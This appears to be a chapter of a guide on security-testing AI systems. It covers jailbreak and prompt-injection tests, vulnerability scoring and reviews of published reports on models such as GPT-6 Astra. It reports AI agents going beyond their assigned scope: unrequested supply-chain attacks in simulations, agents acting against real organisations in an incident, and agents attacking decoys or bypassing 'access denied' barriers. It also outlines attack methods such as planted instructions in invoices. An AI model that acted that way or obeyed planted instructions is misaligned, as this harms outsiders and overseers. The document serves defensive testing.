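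AISI still thinks the added hours are worthwhile. Strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. Developers should not expect models to become harder to attack just because they become more capable. In some cases a stronger model may even be easier to attack, because it can follow a conversation that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

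### The cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5

In 2026, AISI tested the safeguards meant to keep GPT-5.5 from helping with malicious hacking. According to OpenAI, developing a universal jailbreak took six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI could not confirm that the changes worked because the version it received for the second check had a configuration error. The result shows that the earlier configuration was vulnerable, but not how well the released one resisted the same attack.

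Other outside testers also ran campaigns against the cyber safeguards. OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked every severe jailbreak these testers had found and verified. This shows that the repairs worked against those attacks, but finding out whether an expert could devise a new one requires a separate test of the repaired system. AISI tried to check the final configuration, but the attempt failed for a technical reason.

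The biological tests of GPT-5.5 show why testers should separate results by layer. Expert testers who kept trying could get prohibited answers from the model itself, but the separate classifier identified the serious cases. Testing only the finished product could have missed the weakness in the model's training.

### Why refusal rates measure something else

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also gives the rates for other subjects and models.

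| Share of jailbreak attempts refused | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

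OpenAI made the test set by having attacker models write prompts intended to break earlier GPT models, and sent the same prompts to every model. The older models' low scores are partly a result of this method, because a model will do badly on attacks collected for working against it. OpenAI also trained Astra against some of these attackers. To check that Astra had not just learned their patterns, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each category from an attacker it had kept out of the training. Astra's high scores on the whole set therefore suggest that its resistance carries over to at least some unfamiliar attacks.

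Chance explains little of the difference in the cyber scores. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably consistent with the results, runs from 88.4 to 94.4 per cent for Astra and from 53.9 to 64.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts of this kind, so they do not account for an attacker who invents another kind.

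A fixed test set gives every model the same prompts, so a developer can compare versions and notice when a change makes one worse. In a live search, an expert keeps changing the prompts to look for an attack that works. The result is either a working attack and the time it took to find, or no attack within the time available. A model could refuse 91.5 per cent of a fixed set and still have a universal jailbreak that an expert could find in an afternoon.

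The two measures can also diverge in the other direction, as they did for GPT-5.5. A version of the model refused only 57 per cent of the cyber prompts in OpenAI's fixed set, yet experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of its safeguards. One reason is that the fixed-set test ran on the bare model, without the filters that protect the product. Astra's 91.5 per cent refusal rate is also for the bare model, so the full system should refuse more of those prompts. Neither refusal rate can be used to calculate how many hours experts would need to develop a jailbreak.

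OpenAI partly bridges this gap with attackers that hold a conversation and adjust to each answer. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this, and one who repeats a failed idea will do worse. Astra also outperformed earlier models on this test, against attackers that OpenAI had not used in its training.

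Test results can depend as much on the choice of requests as on the choice of attack. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is lower than either of Astra's biology scores on OpenAI's jailbreak set, where the filters were off. SecureBio wrote its own list of requests and may have drawn the line between acceptable and dangerous help in a different place from OpenAI. In an earlier comparison using cyber requests drawn from real use, 92.8 per cent of GPT-5.5's replies complied with policy, compared with 96.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on synthetic requests.

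A model that refuses more often can also refuse more legitimate requests. Astra allowed 95.3 per cent of SecureBio's harmless requests, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds. The problem is greater in cybersecurity, because defenders write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks in its standard configuration and 92 per cent in a configuration for vetted defenders.

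Refusal rates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the successors to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. The 91.5 per cent score from September therefore cannot replace a test of GPT-6.2 Astra. The hacking tests in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) do not measure its refusals either, because they used versions with the cyber safeguards disabled.

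### Testing agents for prompt injection

In a prompt injection test, the user is honest and the tester controls something that the agent reads. To test the bank's assistant, testers would give it a legitimate task, such as paying this month's invoices, and a document with planted instructions, such as a doctored invoice. They would then check whether a forbidden outcome occurred, such as a payment to the attacker's account. They would also run the same task with a clean invoice for comparison.

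Testers should also record whether the assistant finishes the legitimate task. If it stops working whenever it finds a suspicious document, it protects the customer's money, but an attacker could use such documents to stop it from paying the bills.

OpenAI divides these attacks into indirect ones, where the instructions arrive in outside material, and direct ones, where a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Direct attacks are closer to what this section has called jailbreaks. On OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks. Its score on indirect attacks was 99.79 per cent per query, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, so about two in every 1,000 succeeded instead of 38.

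A rate of two in 1,000 may still be too high for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages, and other tests have produced higher rates. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, assembled 1,810 attacks from contests it held earlier in 2026. The attacks targeted agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer, and the forbidden outcomes included data theft and unauthorised payments. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates differ from OpenAI's partly because they count up to 15 attempts instead of one, and partly because the attacks and tasks were different.

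Gray Swan's collection is also a fixed set of attacks, from contests held months before Astra's release, so the figures measure how well older attacks work on the new model. People who could study Astra and adapt their attacks to it might well succeed more often.

In a public competition in 2025, attackers tried to make AI agents built on 22 models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which AISI and Gray Swan produced jointly, reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000, or roughly one in 30, succeeded. That average understates the risk because attackers could keep trying. For most of the forbidden behaviours, nearly every agent broke its rules within 10 to 100 queries.

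AISI also used the results to check whether more capable models resist attack better. It compared models' robustness to the competition's attacks with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the effort a company puts into its defences matters more. The comparison is between existing models, so capability could still help when everything else is equal.

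Planted instructions can also come from sources other than web pages and emails. OpenAI built a simulated message board that an agent could find while carrying out a browsing task, and filled it with posts urging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and followed none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so the rates do not predict how often it would occur in ordinary use. Agents may also do harm without planted instructions, as AISI found when Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations.

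### When software flaws and hijacking combine

An agent consists of a model and ordinary software, and an attacker can use weaknesses in both. CAISI demonstrated this in 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. Its testers found two conventional security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections prevented their exploitation. The testers bypassed those protections by also hijacking the model.

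The combined attack could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. It worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day.

A success rate of one half is high when an attacker can try again, because at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. The repair was quick because part of the weakness lay in ordinary code, which engineers can correct directly. They have no equally precise way to remove a model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

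The case also bears on how testers divide their work. The bank's fraud test left conventional penetration testing to a separate team. If testers divide the work on an agent this way, the software team could dismiss a flaw as unreachable while the model team records a hijacking that appears to do no damage. Someone therefore has to test the flaw and the hijacking together.

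## Turning test results into rated findings

A test produces a log, but the developer needs a short list of problems to fix. Suppose the bank's log contains 400 fraudulent payments that got past the filter. The testers shifted the features of 300 of them and made the other 100 at three in the morning. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, describes a method from Sandia National Laboratories in which the next stage is impact analysis. The testers combine their results, work out how each attack would affect the system's ability to serve its purpose, and propose repairs. If they notice a gap, they can repeat any earlier step.

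### From log entries to findings

Testers begin by repeating each attack. One repeat is enough for the fraud filter, which gives the same payment the same score every time. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so OWASP asks testers to report how often an attack worked instead of a pass or fail. The original success should not count towards this rate, since testers chose the attack because it had worked. If it works in 3 of 20 new runs, the measured rate is 15 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 38 per cent. Readers therefore need the number of runs as well as the rate.

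Testers then merge the entries that one repair would fix into a single finding. The log records all 400 payments the same way, as fraud that the filter allowed. But if the night-time payments passed because of a time-zone error, the filter would still allow the 300 shifted payments after that error was corrected, so there are two findings. Until someone has checked the code, the report should list the time-zone error as a suspected cause.

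Each finding also needs an abuse scenario describing who would exploit the weakness, what steps they would take and what harm would follow. Smith and colleagues assess this harm across the whole system. If the bank's staff check every large payment before the money leaves, the bank loses less from a model that wrongly allows large payments than a reader would expect from the log.

The last part of a finding covers how to repair the flaw. In *AI/ML Security and Safety*, the security firm Trail of Bits promises clients a severity, a difficulty and an exploit scenario for every finding, along with a runnable demonstration that engineers can use to check their fix. The firm also separates immediate fixes from changes to the development process that should prevent similar flaws. The page is an advertisement, but its list reasonably describes what a developer needs.

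### Severity and difficulty

Severity is the harm that would follow if an attack succeeded. Difficulty is what the attacker would need for it to succeed: access, skill, queries and money. Testers should rate the two separately, because a repair often changes one and leaves the other alone. The bank and its testers might agree on these criteria before the test:

| Level | Severity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
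| Low | No customer or bank money lost | Anyone with one stolen card could do it |
| Medium | Losses on a few cards | Needs specialist skill, or resources that a criminal group could buy |
| High | Losses on many cards, continuing until customers complain | Needs the weights, or more attempts than the service allows |

They might also agree that the bank must fix a finding before release if its severity is high and its difficulty is low or medium.

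For prompt injection, OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers already know the published attacks. An attempt is therefore likely if an attacker can type directly into the system. If the attacker has to put the instructions in a document, the likelihood depends on whether they can do so unnoticed. The effort needed to get around a filter matters much more when the harm is minor than when it is severe, because it puts off people who are only playing around. An alert can lower the rating if someone would respond in time to limit the damage.

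Severity depends on how people use the system. OWASP gives the example of a chatbot that an attacker persuades to quote a price, which matters much more if the quote is legally binding. For agents, OWASP also considers how much the agent can do without approval, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it.

### A complete finding for the fraud model

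Suppose the bank's online payment page shows the customer only "passed" or "blocked" but receives the raw score with each answer, so anyone who inspects the page's traffic can read the score. As before, the ring has 200 stolen cards with five attempts each. The finding below draws on the earlier black-box and white-box calculations.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Raw scores let a card ring copy the fraud model and get blocked payments through |
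| Test conditions | Queries to a copy of the model; raw scores returned; five attempts per card; monitoring off |
| Evidence | 38 attempts on eight cards revealed the weights of all 30 features that a fraudster can change. A blocked payment with a score of 0.2 then passed when each feature moved by 0.067 of its range. A payment with a score of 0.4 needed shifts of just over 0.133. |
| Repeatability | Same result every time |
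| Cause | The payment page receives the raw score |
| Abuse scenario | The ring uses eight cards to learn the weights. On each of the other 192, one attempt reveals the card's fixed amount and a second, adjusted payment passes. |
| Severity | High: losses on up to 192 cards, continuing until customers complain |
| Difficulty | Medium: eight stolen cards, some algebra and knowledge of how the bank computes its features |
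| Confidence | High that the attack works on the copy; medium that a ring could set all 30 features independently |
| Immediate repair | Stop sending the score to the payment page |
| Longer-term repair | Look for related attempts across cards, and rely less on features that a fraudster can change |
| Retest | Repeat the attack with scores hidden and the card limit on |

Under the agreed criteria, the bank has to fix this before release. The testers can't calculate the loss because only the bank knows the average value of a fraudulent payment, but they can tell the bank to multiply that value by 192 for a first estimate.

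If the page received only "passed" or "blocked", without scores, the finding would no longer have to hold up the release. The ring would need about 300 attempts against the same fixed amount, and each card allows five, so difficulty would rise from medium to high. Severity would stay high, since the ring would steal just as much if it somehow learned the weights. This example shows why *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists query access with scores and query access without them as separate attacker capabilities.

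Rounding the score would be a much weaker fix because the ring could get around it by making larger changes to each feature.

Hiding the score doesn't stop a former employee who has the weights, or a fraud ring that develops its payments against a similar model, so the testers should record the attack's new difficulty and keep the finding open.

### Where software scoring fits poorly

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 remains the most used, according to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), although version 4.0 is newer. For a flaw whose damage stays within one system, the version 3.1 score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

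exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

The assessor chooses a level for each metric, and the standard assigns that level a value. AV describes where the attacker has to be, AC how complex the attack is, PR what privileges the attacker needs, and UI whether another person has to do something. C, I and A describe the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

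The ring attacks over the internet (0.85). The attack has low complexity (0.77) and requires only an ordinary cardholder's privileges (0.62) and no help from anyone else (0.85). These values give an exploitability score of 2.84. If the assessor counts only a low loss of integrity (0.22), the impact score is 1.41. The two add up to 4.25, which rounds up to 4.3, a medium score.

The formula has no term for the number of queries, so the score is 4.3 whether the page receives raw scores or only labels. But if the assessor decides that the limit of five attempts makes the attack complex, AC falls to 0.44 and the score to 3.1, which is rated low.

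CVSS also has no term for how often an attack works. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a risk score for AI systems, cites research that found CVSS limited where a system's behaviour varies or drifts over time. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applied CVSS 3.1 to language models in healthcare and found no direct way to express attacks that run up the owner's computing bill, or agents that keep calling tools in a loop. It describes version 4.0 as better suited to such systems.

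Installing a patch usually removes a software flaw, so the owner can close the finding. Retraining a model may make an attack succeed less often without removing the weakness, so someone has to decide what remaining success rate is acceptable. The CVSS base score for a flaw is the same whether the chatbot tells jokes or issues binding quotations, though an organisation can adjust the score to its own circumstances.

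Other general schemes can give the same attack a different rating. OWASP's older Risk Rating method multiplies likelihood by impact and, unlike CVSS, takes the attacker's skill into account. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored attacks on language models with both. CVSS rated one attack medium, at 4.3, while the OWASP method rated it low, at 9.0 on a different scale. The OWASP method rated a second attack high at 32.1 and a third medium at 33.1, because it bases ratings on the separate levels of likelihood and impact rather than on their product.

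Bitton and colleagues built a severity score for attacks on models. They had security experts rank the attributes of attacks and used the rankings to weight the score. They argue that existing tools don't account for what a file or program is used for. For example, changing a file of training data can influence every decision the resulting model makes, whereas changing another file on the same computer may affect little beyond that file.

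### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for language-model agents. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and Spektion's *AI Security* still gives it as the current version in mid-2026. The system starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

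uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

The assessor scores each of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and F is the total. T is 1 if attackers already use the weakness, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong protection.

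In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factors total 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With M at 1, the result is 7.1, which raises the rating from low to high. In such cases, OWASP advises giving the agent less autonomy, fewer tools or a shorter memory instead of concentrating on the technical flaw, which is useful when no patch exists.

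AIVSS distinguishes poorly between findings on a capable agent. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. With the same settings and factors totalling 6.5, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would get 6.3, and almost all of that score describes the agent rather than the flaw. AIVSS still leaves out success rates. One factor covers how much the agent's behaviour varies, but an attack that works half the time can get the same score as one that works once in 1,000 attempts.

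OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025, and they ranked manipulation of an agent's goals among the most serious risks, close behind access control failures. However, the worked example of goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten. The two ratings conflict less than they seem to, because the contributors rated the whole category and the example is a mild case.

OWASP warns assessors against averaging the scores or ranking findings within the same band by their decimals, because the distance between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the distance between 9 and 10. It describes the 0.67 for strong protection as a provisional value that the project agreed on and still has to check against experience. It is also working on decision trees, in which assessors would answer a series of questions to arrive at an action. AIVSS would add little to CVSS for the bank's fraud filter,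 because the filter uses no tools, follows no written instructions and works with no other agents.

### An automated report on a text classifier

Software can also write the whole report. A six-page example is *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024) from AIShield, a Bosch business that sells protection for AI models. AIShield's tool used grey-box access and 20,000 queries to try to copy a text classifier. On 1,400 samples, the original classified 96 per cent correctly and the copy 73 per cent. The summary reads "Critical Defense Recommended: Yes" and warns of significant financial, legal and reputational consequences.

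The copy made 378 errors on those samples, nearly seven times as many as the original's 56. A competitor selling the stolen copy would have a much worse product than the original. The number of classes also affects how impressive 73 per cent is, because guessing gets 50 per cent right with two equally common classes and 10 per cent with ten.

AIShield's report gives two different figures for its main result, relative accuracy. In the body of the report, AIShield defines this as the share of inputs on which the original model and its copy agree, and puts it at 74 per cent. The summary lists relative accuracy as 73 per cent, but that figure is the copy's accuracy against the correct answers.

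Even a rough copy can be dangerous, because an attacker can use it to prepare transfer attacks on the original. AIShield could have tested this by altering texts until the copy misclassified them and then sending them to the original, but it reports no such test. It also gives no abuse scenario, leaving out what the classifier is for, who would want a copy, and whether the service would let an outsider send 20,000 queries. The report lists many extraction techniques but doesn't identify the one that produced this copy. It also lists seven general categories of software weakness without linking any of them to a fault in this system.

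These results show only that the tool built a partial copy with grey-box access and 20,000 queries. The copy's usefulness to an attacker is unknown. The report has no severity scale, so "critical" may mean only that AIShield considers a defence essential. Either way, the wording is stronger than the evidence. AIShield proposes two remedies, hardening the model with AIShield's own attack samples and using its real-time protection product. Its commercial interest is a reason to want an independent rating before buying either one, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

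### Judgement and disagreement between raters

Testers use judgement because the facts that decide a rating differ between systems. For the fraud filter, the decisive fact was a limit of five attempts per card, which a general formula is unlikely to include. Someone also has to choose the formula's inputs. If an assessor rates the fraud filter's loss of integrity as high instead of low, the CVSS score rises from 4.3 to 6.5. Depending on this choice and the one about complexity, two competent people could defend scores from 3.1 to 6.5 for the same weakness.

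A rating may depend more on the tester than on the model. If one tester rates a flaw "high" and another rates it "medium", a developer can't compare their reports and could be tempted to hire the more lenient tester. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* warns that organisations may read the CVSS criteria differently and reach different scores for the same flaw. It establishes that this problem exists, but not how common it is.

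OWASP's survey doesn't show how closely raters agree either. The average ratings of the ten risks differed by at most 31 per cent of the scale, but they could be that close even if contributors disagreed sharply, because averaging can cancel out their differences. Measuring agreement requires several people to rate the same findings independently.

Suppose that two testers each rate the same 20 findings and agree on 14, or 70 per cent. Some of this agreement is luck. If both rate half of the findings high, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent low, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 per cent by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

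κ = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so these testers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A firm could run this exercise on its own old findings in a day or two.

Written criteria should help, but raters can still read them differently. AIVSS describes each level of its ten factors. An agent gets 1 for self-modification if it can alter its tools or control flow, or write or run code, and 0.5 if it can change only its own instructions or settings. OWASP gave the assistant in the changed-goal example a 1 because it updates its own goal. A second rater could reasonably choose 0.5, which would lower the factor total to 6 and the score from 7.1 (high) to 6.7 (medium).

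A second rater is most useful when they rate the finding before seeing the first rating. If the two raters disagree, they can often trace the difference to a fact they can check, such as whether the card limit also applies to online payments. If they still disagree after checking, the report should include both ratings and the reasons for each.

Testers should also state confidence separately from severity. The fraud finding is severe, but it assumes that a ring could set all 30 features independently. If the testers had lowered the severity to medium because of that doubt, the bank would not know that a few trial purchases could show whether the assumption holds.

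## What published security reports say and leave out

Customers and other outsiders usually see only what the tester or the developer chooses to publish, not the tester's log. These documents differ so much that even two about the same model can be hard to compare. The four examples discussed here show the range. Three are from September 2026 and cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the fourth is older and closer to an ordinary software audit.

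### A review of the code around a vision model

YOLOv7 is a free model that finds objects in pictures and video quickly enough for live use. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits examined it. Two consultants drew up a threat model, and two others used it to decide which parts of the code to read most closely. They had the full source code, the academic papers and the user documentation, and the work took four engineer-weeks.

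The threat model covers both the program and the sources of data and software. In one scenario, a developer collects training pictures from a list of web addresses. One of the domains expires, an attacker takes it over, and the attacker's pictures end up in the training data.

The reviewers reported 12 findings, of which five were high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. All five high-severity flaws could let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. One involves pickle, the format in which YOLOv7 saves models. A pickle file can contain code as well as weights, and the computer runs that code when it loads the file. An attacker could use a doctored model file to steal a user's passwords while the detector kept working normally. Crighton and colleagues advise loading files in a mode that accepts only weights, and later switching to a format that can't carry code.

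Crighton and colleagues concluded that the code is "not suitable for security-critical applications", such as self-driving cars. The bank's rule in the previous section would not have delayed a release over any of the five findings, because the reviewers also rated them as highly difficult to exploit. An attacker would first have to get the victim to use a malicious file or folder name. The reviewers were stricter than the bank's rule because they had a particular use in mind, in which they considered any chance of an outsider running code on the machine unacceptable. They also based their conclusion on the project's lack of tests for its individual parts. They rated this finding only as informational, but it led them to expect more faults that they had not found.

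The verdict covers the code, not whether a sticker on a road sign would fool the trained detector, which was outside the review's scope. The reviewers also lacked the time to check each part of the model against the paper that specifies it. Automated tools were of limited help. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) reports that the firm's own scanning rules for machine-learning code found one security issue and several quality problems.

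### Two results on whether Astra keeps to its task

For its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested a pre-release version in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber filters off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they trust, such as a software package they install.

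A simulation protects outsiders if a test goes wrong. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s August 2026 *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI said that it tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some filters disabled.

By contrast, OpenAI writes in its system card of 3 September that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the prize in the surrounding test software, where an agent could get it by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. In another test, agents met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around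 it in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI ran both tests without its production safeguards, so the filters don't explain the conflict with AISI's result.

One possible explanation is that AISI's figures count completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-5.6 Sol started an attack in 60 per cent of runs and finished a tenth of them, while Astra started one in 30 per cent and finished nearly all. Sol would complete attacks in 6 per cent of runs and Astra in almost 30 per cent, although Astra was half as likely to start one. The tests also differed in their tasks and surroundings, which may affect whether a model respects a boundary.

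A reader needs the number of attempts as well as the number of completed attacks to choose between these explanations. But AISI's figure matters more to someone deciding whether to run the model without filters, because a completed attack does the same damage whatever led to it. OpenAI concedes that a zero rate on two planted targets is limited evidence about other tasks. It expanded this caveat on 9 September, six days after publishing the card, and recorded the change in a log at the top.

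### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected against attack), real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, and in September it concluded that Astra had reached it.

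Part of the outside evidence came from Irregular, a company that tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests. The most realistic, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
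|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels do not match the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The failure of both models at the Elite level may therefore be weaker evidence of their limits than the label suggests, particularly as there were only seven Elite challenges, according to OpenAI's card.

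Irregular designed the tasks in the other two sets. On ten long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for Astra. The models were closer on short exercises, and in evasion they were nearly equal, at 51 and 52 per cent. The large rise on FrontierCyber therefore doesn't mean that Astra improved at every part of an attack.

Irregular also describes three of the flaws that Astra found. One let Astra run its own code on a widely used database server. Another let a phone app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. The third was in a browser that was tested with its sandbox, a barrier that contains malicious web pages, switched off. Irregular says a complete attack would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. In its paragraph on these tests, OpenAI lists browsers among the successes without mentioning the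 sandbox, though it repeats that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded.

Irregular concludes that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", which is a weaker claim than OpenAI's. Irregular's results alone would not support a Critical rating, because both parts of OpenAI's definition of that rating require hardened targets.

The evidence on hardened targets came from OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra the source code of well-known products, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, then supervised without suggesting ideas. Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. In an operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to develop an exploit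 that gave an ordinary user greater privileges.

OpenAI has given two different descriptions of the operating-system result. In the card, it says that Astra used one of the flaws it had found to complete the exploit. In a separate account of its preparations for the release, OpenAI says that Astra combined several flaws. The two descriptions may refer to different runs, but readers can't check because OpenAI has withheld the product's name and the details of the exploit.

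Two public examples, a browser and an operating system, are also weak evidence for "many" hardened systems, although the second part of the definition doesn't require many. If OpenAI rated Astra too high, the main harm is unnecessary safeguards and restrictions. Rating it too low would have put a dangerous model on sale with too little protection, so the uncertainty is a reason for caution.

OpenAI discloses a weakness in one of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser component. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded with a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that set, Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and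 found two previously unknown flaws.

### What the Zero Energy test measured

AISI's December 2026 report describes a test called Zero Energy, in which GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, took over the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing the network with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The report gives a capability result but does not measure how hard the safeguards are to get past.

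CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* explains that, to succeed, a model had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in the research network. AISI gave the models this goal but no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

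Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration in the test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, although they had no login details. The test therefore shows what the models could do once inside the simulated company's systems, but not whether they could have got in from the internet. The company also had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an intrusion and respond.

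A model that succeeds in every test from inside the network may therefore succeed much less often in real attacks. Suppose an attacker had a 50% chance each of getting past the model's safeguards, entering the network and avoiding the security staff. If these chances were independent, a model that always succeeded from inside would succeed in one attempt in eight. The true chances are unknown and an attacker can try again, but the 12 successful runs did not measure any of these chances.

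AISI believes the result is more likely to understate the models' abilities than to overstate them, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The National Cyber Security Centre thought the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones. The network also had no cloud services or real users, both of which a real attacker could use to get in. The lack of users may have made the test harder, though the network had no security staff, which made it easier.

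Press coverage focused on speed, as in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest of the 12 runs took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The average run took around 15 hours. The median cost was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A checklist for comparing reports

Readers can put the same six questions to each of these documents. AISI's two reports share a column below.

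| Question | Crighton and colleagues | AISI | Irregular | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version did they test? | One numbered version of the code | September: pre-release GPT-6 Astra. December: three named models | "GPT-6 Astra", with no further detail | Several, with and without safeguards |
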